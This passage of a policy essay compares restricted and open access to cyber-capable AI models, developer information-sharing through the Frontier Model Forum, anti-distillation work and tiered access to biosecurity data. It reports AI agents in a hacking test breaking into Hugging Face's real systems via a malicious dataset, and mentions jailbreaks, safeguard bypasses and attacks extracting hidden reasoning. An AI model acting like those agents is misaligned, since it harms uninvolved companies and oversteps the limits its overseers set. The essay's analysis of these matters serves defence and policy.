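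Needing only a few laboratories to agree didn't guarantee success. Szilard needed only a handful and failed because of one, while the recombinant DNA moratorium involved far more and apparently held for the seven months until Asilomar. But Berg asked for less. His letter covered only certain experiments and promised a meeting to reconsider them, whereas Szilard's telegram proposed a delay "until further notice".

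Detection helped less than the theory of repeated games suggests. It was easy to notice when Joliot-Curie or the Brown researchers published, but by then the other parties had nothing left to protect. An agreement to keep one particular secret usually ends with the first defection, so it needs a way to prevent publication, whereas a jailbreak pool can survive a member cheating. A breach of an agreement not to do an experiment can still be corrected afterwards, as NIH was able to do with the San Francisco breach, even though that breach was hard to spot.

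Control over money or journals looks like the best explanation for the successes, since Breit had the editors and NIH had the grants, but neither was always enough. The editor of the *Physical Review* had already joined Szilard's effort in 1939, and it failed anyway. By June 1940 the war had silenced the French and British, which left mainly American authors to persuade, and the fall of France had changed many of their minds. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan. It is hard to know how well the editors would have done without the war. Grants gave NIH no influence over Genentech and came too late to stop the H5N1 papers. Large AI developers pay for their own research and publish on their own websites, so a funder or an editor would have even less influence over them.

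Secrecy gains less time when outsiders can easily reproduce the work. It gave GPT-2's developers six months. Fermi's silence about carbon lasted much longer, but partly because German physicists made a mistake that nobody could have counted on.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, especially when the cases also differ in period, subject and danger. They also aren't a random sample. They became famous because people argued about them in public, so secrets that scientists kept and little-noticed failures that did no harm are probably missing. In three of the four cases the feared disaster has not happened, and nobody can say how much of that is due to restraint. The two fission attempts are the most useful comparison because they involved many of the same people, but the war complicates even that comparison.

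The evidence better supports a narrower lesson about timing. Szilard's allies sent Joliot-Curie's group in France a definite proposal eight weeks after Szilard's first letter and two weeks after the group had published. Weart thinks the group might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

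## Restricted and open model access for security defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its plan for sharing the model. Unlike Szilard, Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement, because it owned the model. OpenAI runs a similar programme. Other companies think defenders should instead have models they can download and run themselves.

### Project Glasswing

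Anthropic started Project Glasswing with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected them to use Mythos on their own systems and open-source software. They might search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, or run *penetration tests*, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

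The $100 million in credits covered heavy use during this trial period. Of the $4 million in donations, $2.5 million went to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains widely used server software. Partners had to do little in return except share lessons where they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and published a first update after 45 days.

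Participants could use Mythos through the cloud services of Anthropic's rivals Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but none of the three had to offer a model of its own in exchange.

Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

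The expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. Without a full list, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic chose the organisations that most needed the model or the ones most likely to become large customers.

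### Who counted the flaws

In May, Anthropic published a total of more than ten thousand serious flaws, apparently the sum of what the partners had found in their own software. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check the total, because partners keep the details secret until users have had time to install the fixes. Anthropic didn't say how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed. Mozilla, which also tested Mythos, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, so a company with its own security engineers can evidently work through a long list.

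Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six security firms it hired, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. Anthropic reported that about 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, and the ratings were as inflated for their code, only about 6,200 of their ten thousand flaws would be serious.

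Repairs to open-source software have been slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had repaired 97 of them. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and maintainers had repaired 629, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The repaired share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unrepaired flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The low share partly reflects how many of the reports were new. But even if all 629 repairs were to flaws reported by May, only 39% of those flaws would have been fixed after more than five months. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

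The dashboard probably overstates how much the programme achieved. About 63% of the reports went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found several cases in which a fix came out before Anthropic reported the flaw, so those maintainers hadn't needed its help. In another search, VulnCheck found 40 entries in the public catalogue of flaws that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly credited Glasswing. But flaws often enter the catalogue only after a fix, so the search is weak evidence of what the partners found in private.

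### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, vets individuals as well as organisations. In April OpenAI named 17 companies that had joined, mostly banks and security firms. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced $10 million in credits, a tenth of what Anthropic offered, for teams with a record of fixing open-source software and critical infrastructure.

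OpenAI has released a series of models trained for security work. It had GPT-5.4-Cyber by April, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August, when OpenAI also divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

OpenAI screens requests with filters before the model answers, and it also trains the model itself to refuse some requests. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from the general-purpose model, while Daybreak Red offers a different model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of these, the Blue version 2.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

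So Blue gives a defender almost no extra help with the work that most resembles an attack. It is meant for reviewing code, studying malware and responding to break-ins, which the filters sometimes block by mistake. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they are consistent with complaints from some outside researchers. Those researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also did worse than the general model on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

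Applicants must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal promises about their use of the model. Since 1 September OpenAI has also required individuals to log in with a physical security key. Vetting can go wrong for honest users. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user described losing Blue access after more than a month because of a fault OpenAI had confirmed. OpenAI asked the user to verify again, the system returned "ineligible", and support staff said they couldn't change the result. Another user reported losing access on 19 August. Two posts don't show how common this is, but a defender who loses access during an attack needs someone who can restore it quickly.

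OpenAI was more cautious with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that in September OpenAI gave access to Astra's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, and declined to name them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced another specialised model on 5 November, at first for a limited number of Red customers. By then "thousands" of professionals were using Daybreak, and OpenAI had promised the $1 billion in subsidised access.

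GPT-6 Cyber's early results included at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. News reports differ on how far repairs had progressed. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched all the flaws, whereas TechCrunch reported only that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 "potential issues" in Linux. TechCrunch's version seems more plausible, given how slowly maintainers have worked through Anthropic's reports. TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per potential issue.

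### Comparing the two programmes

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on 6 October, when it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and began transferring Glasswing's members to the most restricted one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes what each tier allows and what evidence applicants need.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday defence | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
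| Testing that resembles an attack | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users each | Daybreak Red, for organisations and individuals |
| The most sensitive work | Specialized Access, with up to 25 users per organisation | Astra's full cyber capabilities, for a small group of testers |
| How restrictions change | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Blue removes filters; Red adds models trained to refuse less |

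A researcher working alone can therefore apply for OpenAI's specialised models, but can apply only for the lowest tier of Anthropic's access. Anthropic asks organisations for much more evidence at the higher tiers. A small penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and proof of recent work for a client. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

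Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though the longer reviews have been running late. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI also decides for itself who keeps access, so a firm that relies on either company's model needs that company's continued approval.

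### Would a common vetting scheme help?

Cisco and the four other companies in both programmes had to answer much the same questions from two developers. A shared scheme would spare applicants the second round of paperwork and let developers tell each other about customers expelled for misuse. Without one, a customer that OpenAI removes can apply to Anthropic, which may not know why OpenAI removed it.

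Four employees of the cable company Comcast argue for a public framework in a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the US think tank the Aspen Institute. They compare access to powerful models with coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report software flaws to the maker before publishing them. Before that practice developed, researchers sometimes published flaws without warning, and companies sometimes denied them or threatened the researchers. Shared rules gave companies time to fix flaws and helped researchers gain legal protection.

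Comparing model access to vulnerability disclosure is useful but incomplete. A researcher who follows disclosure rules reports one flaw to the software's maker, who can then fix it. A developer that grants model access provides a tool that may find new flaws every day, so someone has to keep checking how the recipient uses it.

The paper says that a framework should answer five questions:

- **Who is eligible?** Priority should go to organisations whose failure would threaten public safety, the economy or national security, or whose technology is likely to reveal important flaws. Applicants should be able to see the criteria.
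- **What must participants do?** They should keep the model secure, test in an organised way and share what they learn.
- **Who gets access when?** A few organisations should start, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads.
- **Who convenes the scheme?** Existing bodies, such as the councils through which US infrastructure companies coordinate, could do so.
- **Who sets the rules?** Somebody has to define misuse, monitor it and fix the penalties in advance.

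Anthropic now publishes detailed criteria for its lower tiers, which partly answers the question about eligibility. Both programmes fall well short on sharing lessons, because a partner can learn a great deal and tell the others little. The paper also raises the concern that no developer knows enough about every industry to choose partners wisely, and that secret choices give some companies an advantage over their competitors. Comcast would plainly benefit if communications companies got priority, but the concern about gaps is reasonable, since Glasswing's first eleven partners didn't include a power, water or hospital company.

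A single scheme has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose two developers vet applicants independently, and each admits 2% of attackers and rejects 10% of honest defenders. An attacker who applies to both has about a 4% chance of getting a model, and an honest defender has a 1% chance of getting neither. With one common decision, the attacker's chance falls to 2%, but the defender's chance of getting nothing rises to 10%. An attacker who deceives a common scheme also gets both models. In practice the difference would be smaller, since two developers that check the same documents tend to make the same mistakes.

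Developers could avoid much of this by sharing the checks on applicants but deciding separately whom to admit. For example, one organisation could confirm that a hospital exists, that the applicant works there and that the hospital controls the systems it wants to test. A defender that one developer rejected could still get access from another, and the developers would be less open to the accusation that they had agreed to refuse a customer.

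### When a government controls access

Anthropic doesn't fully control access to its own models. On 9 June 2026 it put Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model with protections against misuse, on general sale. Requests about certain high-risk topics in cybersecurity or biology went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Glasswing's partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Three days later Anthropic suspended both models, including for its Glasswing partners, Red Hot Cyber reports. A US government export-control directive had required it to suspend all access.

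The controls lasted 18 days. According to a notice on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. That set did not include its partners in other countries. A power company that had arranged its repairs around Mythos lost access through no fault of its own, and Anthropic could not have prevented this through vetting.

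Governments also take part in less abrupt ways. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GPT-5.4-Cyber and its safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release before making it more widely available. CyberScoop reported that President Trump signed a scaled-back executive order on AI security hours after Anthropic announced the June expansion of Glasswing. Since October, the US government has helped Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, so a European grid operator that wants this tier needs to satisfy both a foreign company and a foreign government. The US government may know about threats that Anthropic doesn't, but it also has reasons to favour American organisations.

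### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In late July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open models for cyber defence. It had 27 founding members, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands*, including Dell, Hugging Face, IBM and Red Hat. Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks were also founding members. These six had been launch partners of Glasswing, so they evidently saw no conflict between using a restricted model and promoting open ones.

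The Alliance wants companies and governments to have models and tools that they can inspect, alter and run on their own machines. Its main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test of their hacking ability. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines and then moved into other systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers allowed Hugging Face to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

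The example supports the Alliance's case less strongly than it first appears, because Hugging Face might have been able to do the same analysis if it had already held vetted access to a closed model with fewer filters. The June suspension of Mythos is better evidence, because a model on a defender's own servers keeps working when the developer or a government withdraws the hosted one. A defender may also be unwilling to send stolen passwords or details of an attack to an outside company. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although it exempts some customers.

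Nvidia conceded that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argued that such risks "are not unique to open systems". This is true, but only a hosted model lets the developer cut off a user who misuses it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument, since organisations that run their own models need chips.

The Alliance builds on the Open Source Security Foundation and on Akrites, a Linux Foundation effort to coordinate repairs to open-source software. Help Net Security reported no requirement that members contribute models, money or staff. Without one, the Alliance is closer to a campaign for open models than to a pool of shared resources. A company can join, praise open models and leave others to pay for training them. The Alliance's main example, GLM-5.2, shows how easily this can happen, because Z.ai, a Chinese company, had paid to develop it.

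### BLOOM, a jointly built open model

BLOOM shows that a large group can build an open model together. More than a thousand researchers worked on it through BigScience, a project that Hugging Face coordinated, and published the weights in July 2022. According to BigScience's paper *BLOOM* (2022), the model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Volunteers divided into groups that collected text, designed the model and tested it.

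The French state made the most expensive contribution, about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Training took three and a half months on 384 Nvidia chips. Engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft helped with the software, and academics contributed much of the research. The project largely avoided the free-rider problem because one sponsor covered the main expense and the researchers got their names on a well-known paper. The researchers also had no competing product to protect, unlike the developers that might build a shared security model today.

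BigScience tried to limit misuse of BLOOM through its licence, which let users download, alter and share the model but forbade uses such as impersonating people without their consent, giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who passed on an altered version had to include the same restrictions. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict a misused copy remotely, though it had no practical way to do this on somebody else's computer.

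These terms might have deterred a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a ransomware gang would ignore them. BLOOM was also much weaker than today's models and had no special ability to find software flaws, so the absence of a disaster involving it is only weak evidence that releasing a modern security model under a similar licence would be safe.

### Who pays for defence

Other AI companies free-ride when Anthropic and OpenAI pay to protect software that all of them use, but the two companies also benefit substantially. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. Selective access also lets both companies limit the danger from their strongest models while earning money from them, according to Axios.

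Anthropic's falling prices also suggest a growing market more than a charity. Mythos 5.2, available by December, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. Developers will probably supply plenty of scanning to large companies whether or not their rivals do, because those companies can pay for it.

Open-source maintainers are a different case because many are volunteers with no budget for this. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help them, and OpenAI now uses some of its own computing power to find and patch flaws in their software for free. But credits only pay for using a model, and the shortage is of people who can check a report, write a safe repair and get users to install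 it. Each developer would like someone else to pay those people, because it is easier to advertise the flaws its model finds than the repairs a volunteer makes.

Two developers searching the same code may also duplicate each other's work. The overlap is hard to measure, but it isn't complete. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox by May with help from Mythos, and OpenAI still found at least 81 new ones later in the year. Some may have been in code Mozilla had added since May. Mythos had probably missed others, in which case the second search was well worth paying for.

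OpenAI's open letter of August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asked for a joint effort, but a company could sign it sincerely and still wait for the others to do the expensive work.

The Alliance has a harder free-rider problem than the restricted programmes because a developer can charge for a restricted model, while anyone can use an open one without paying the company that trained it. Nvidia could recover some of the cost by selling chips, and a government could pay, as France did for BLOOM. A security company that sells neither chips nor computing has much less reason to train a strong model for its competitors to use.

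### What small defenders get

Anthropic first gave organisations with large security teams restricted access to Mythos. This was sensible because one fix by Microsoft or Apple protects many people who will never use Mythos. But those fixes don't help a town whose custom billing system has a flaw, or a clinic that hasn't installed the latest update.

In June, Anthropic offered state and local bodies in the United States a $15 million programme. Hoodline (2026) reports that each eligible body could get $100,000 in credits, plus training and help in groups of limited size. Even if the whole sum went on credits, it would cover only 150 bodies, and the country has about 90,000 local governments. OpenAI's $1 billion offer is much larger. But subsidies don't supply staff, and a town with one overworked technician may not be able to act on what the model finds.

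Defense Access is less demanding than Glasswing was. It is open to anyone with a paid plan who passes the checks, and the conditions are mostly good security practice. From 15 December, for example, organisations must use a login method that resists phishing (the theft of passwords through fake websites). A hospital that can't meet this requirement probably needs help with its logins more than it needs a model that finds unknown flaws.

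Many small organisations will instead reach these models through a security company. Anthropic began working with such companies in August to build Mythos 5 into their products. The customer sees a result, such as a suggested patch, but can't give the model instructions. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar partner programme. A hospital can also hire a firm whose staff use Claude and send the hospital a finished report, if Anthropic has approved the service. This is sensible for small defenders, but it makes the developers' decisions about which security companies to approve more important, since a company without approval may lose customers to one that has it.

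Anyone is allowed to run an open model, but doing so can be expensive. BLOOM's parameters alone take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a user needs at least five chips of the kind that BigScience used to train it, and somebody who can operate them. A clinic that can't afford a security engineer is unlikely to have these. It could rent the model from a hosting company, but that company could then cut off its access or see its data. For now, the ability to run a model independently mainly helps organisations like Hugging Face, which already have the machines and the expertise.

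### What could leak

Attackers may still encounter a hosted model when access to it is restricted. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2, which is limited to vetted applicants, and Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An outsider who finds a way around Fable's safeguards could therefore gain some of Mythos's abilities without stealing its weights or deceiving the people who vet applicants. The vetting can protect the public only as well as Fable's safeguards do.

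Giving users only results, without letting them instruct the model, reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it, because a description of a flaw is useful to an attacker even when the model refuses to write the attack. Anthropic intends its scanning product for code the customer owns, but a criminal who uploaded somebody else's code and got past the product's checks could learn where that code was weak. Vendors that build Mythos into their own products also have to enforce the limits, and one careless vendor could expose the model to thousands of customers.

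The model can also do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment, and the Hugging Face break-in showed how an agent in a security test could attack a real company. OpenAI used a simulation of that incident when training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits its users set. When an agent misbehaves on a developer's servers, the developer can at least examine the record and close the account, whereas only the user may know if an open model does the same.

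An open model has no access controls, so the danger of releasing one depends on what it adds to the models attackers already have. If the Alliance published a model about as capable as GLM-5.2, criminals would gain little, and defenders might gain a model that is better documented and easier to use. If it published one as capable as Mythos, both defenders and ransomware gangs everywhere could run it without permission from Anthropic or the US government.

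## Sharing hazardous data and threat information between developers

Glasswing and Daybreak each give defenders access to one company's model, while the Frontier Model Forum lets competing developers tell each other about dangers in their own models and about the people attacking them. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025), the Forum reported that every member had signed an agreement to do this. The members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope. Meserole testified that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were parties to it by June 2026.

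The agreement is voluntary. It defines what members may tell each other and gives them some legal protection for doing so, but the announcement mentions no minimum contribution. A company could apparently sign, read everything the others send and share nothing itself without breaking the rules.

### Three classes of information

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, such as a jailbreak or the result of data poisoning (planting harmful examples in its training data). A company that has already fixed its own model loses little security by sharing a jailbreak, but it saves its rivals the work of finding it.

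A threat is an attempt to manipulate a model or access it without permission. Members can share who is behind an attack, how it works, or technical traces that help others recognise it. They have good reason to share this information, because an attacker that fails at one developer will probably try another, and a warning reveals little about the sender's own model.

A capability of concern is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or acting without human direction. Developers have the most to lose from sharing this kind of information, because a company that tells five competitors what its unreleased model can do also tells them how far ahead it is. Anthropic, for example, could have used the agreement to warn the other members about Mythos a month before announcing it, but that would have given them a month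 to prepare competing products. Developers would be similarly reluctant to share this information with the government clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

### What the members have exchanged

The Forum first tried the idea on findings that members had already chosen to publish, which made them easy cases. It arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about Anthropic's findings on several jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

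In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged information of all three kinds, giving security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols as examples. A repository is more useful than a single jailbreak because a developer can test its model against all of it and look for patterns. The Forum gave no example of a capability of concern, so the report is only weak evidence that members share the information they have most reason to withhold.

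The members also worked together on *dual-use prompts*, requests that an honest user and an attacker might word identically. A question about how a virus infects cells could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning to spread disease. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer such requests in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for evaluating the answers. Common guidance helps because, under separate policies, a user whom one model refuses can ask another.

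The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. According to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*, the Forum also has experts review its material on AI and cyberattacks before publication, in case it would help an attacker. But the February update doesn't specify whether each member keeps its own copy of a repository, or what happens to a member that leaks one.

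### What outsiders cannot check

The Forum gave no figures for how much its members had shared and didn't name the contributors. Its statement is good evidence that the pool exists, but it doesn't help establish whether any members were free-riding, because it would be true whether all six companies had contributed equally or two had supplied nearly everything.

A simple count wouldn't settle the matter. Meserole argues that information-sharing channels should favour useful signals over volume, and a thousand variations on a jailbreak that everybody has already fixed are worth less than one jailbreak that works on all six companies' models. A neutral tester, like the one described earlier, could instead test the models when each jailbreak arrives and again a month later, and the Forum could publish the total scores. The scores would show whether the pool improves safety without embarrassing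 anyone, but they wouldn't reveal what members had withheld.

Research funding is easier to measure than information sharing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum allocated more than $10 million in research funding through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund. The projects included the Virology Capability Test, an evaluation for AI models. A company can pay for a test like this without telling its competitors anything about its own models.

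### Admitting other developers

The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to produce artifacts that would help the wider field but are too sensitive to publish. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Forum added that developers might voluntarily tell government agencies about a new capability or early internal test results, and called for clearer protections for those who share information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

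Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, nor any startup belongs to the Forum. They are obvious candidates for admission, but each new member increases the risk of a leak, as with the secret test set discussed earlier. Startups are also likely to receive more information than they share at first, because they employ fewer people to look for vulnerabilities.

### Joint work against distillation

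The Forum's best-known joint effort concerns adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another developer's outputs. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. The story relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the full version in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

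Pooling data can help developers detect distillation because copiers spread their requests among several companies. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory (2026), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, describes copiers that automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one. Suppose each of five developers investigates any customer that sends it more than 1,000 suspicious requests a day. A copier that sends 900 to each developer avoids investigation, although it sends 4,500 in total.

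To catch such a copier, the developers have to compare records. Just Security cites a list by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of data worth sharing: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashes would let two companies see that they had received the same prompt without showing each other their customers' messages. But a copier could avoid a match between ordinary hashes by changing one word.

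The companies also have a strong commercial reason to help each other. If a copier gets what it needs from Google and sells a cheap imitation, OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers too. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said US officials have estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. Even if that estimate is far too high, each developer gains when its least careful competitor gets better at spotting copiers. Each therefore has less reason to free-ride here than in a jailbreak pool.

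Bloomberg's sources said the cooperation was limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allowed them to share. According to Just Security, Meserole said at the June hearing that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Both accounts could be accurate. The companies may have described suspicious activity to each other and then each closed accounts without discussing a common response. But Bloomberg also reported that they hoped to identify the copiers and stop them, and two months later they had apparently not begun discussing in the Forum how to stop them. They may have done so elsewhere, since Meserole was describing only what members had done in the Forum. Antitrust law is also a convenient explanation for companies that would rather not share. Writers in Just Security, whose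 institute advised on a bill to relax the law, consider it a central obstacle but concede that competition and personal rivalries may matter too.

Developers have also published some of what they learned. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. This reasoning is valuable to someone copying a model because it can contain steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's later *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that, in the company's own tests, new safeguards had reduced the average success rate of such attacks from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

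Publication helps every developer, including those outside the Forum, and it earns the company credit. However, copiers can read the same posts, so a company has to leave out details that would help them, even when other developers could use the information. A confidential pool is the better place to share such details.

In her April testimony, Toner recommended that work against distillation focus on measures that also counter other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse. This would make the work more useful to the public, because a system that detects links between hundreds of fake accounts could expose a criminal gang as well as someone copying a model. A system built only to protect the companies' revenue might ignore the gang. Toner also warned companies against using intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments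 and the public understand the risks.

### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Biologists and software developers have jointly repaired a weakness in a different kind of safeguard, and they left a much fuller public record. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check orders for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a team led from Microsoft found that this software could not reliably detect versions of dangerous proteins that open-source AI tools had redesigned to evade it. The team did this part of the research on computers, so it didn't establish that the redesigned proteins would function.

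The project began in late 2023 as a case study for a workshop. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers modelled their approach on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. They alerted DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and spent ten months working confidentially with partners on tests and patches. They delayed publication until the patches were widely used, and the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

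The patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to keep their harmful function. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the patched tools broadly held up under a harder test. Much the same group did both studies. The contributors listed in Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* include employees of Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience. Both companies sell synthetic DNA, so some of the people reporting the improvement worked for companies that benefit from it.

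The incentives to share were unusually favourable in Microsoft's case. Microsoft wasn't competing with the DNA companies, so it lost no sales by warning them. The companies got a fix for a weakness that could have led to a disaster and ruined their reputations. By contrast, a developer that gives its competitors a jailbreak repository improves products that compete directly with its own.

### Tiered access through IBBIS

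Other scientists needed the paper's data to check the results, but somebody could use the same data to evade screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to hold more back.

The researchers chose tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, holds the data and software. It divides them into levels by hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Applicants must provide their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to pass it on.

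The arrangement also provides for IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and to hand its role to another trusted organisation if it has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely. In the H5N1 dispute, redaction failed partly because no agency would vet researchers. This time IBBIS had agreed to do so and had funding, and *Science* accepted the plan. Wittmann and colleagues also put the supplementary data from their 2026 study under IBBIS's control.

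A non-disclosure agreement lets IBBIS take action against a researcher who leaks the data, but IBBIS can't get the data back. It also can't stop a skilled person from repeating the work, because the design tools were open source. The tiers mainly prevent people from getting the finished results without doing the work themselves.

### Comparing the two pools

The table compares the Forum's exchange with the data that Microsoft placed with IBBIS.

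| | Frontier Model Forum | IBBIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The Forum's announcement and update don't specify | IBBIS |
| Who can get it | Six member companies, with a trial for others planned | Researchers whom an expert committee approves |
| Who pays | Industry supports the Forum, and members pay for their own discoveries | Microsoft, through an endowment |
| What stops people from taking without giving | No published rule | Nothing, because recipients don't have to contribute |

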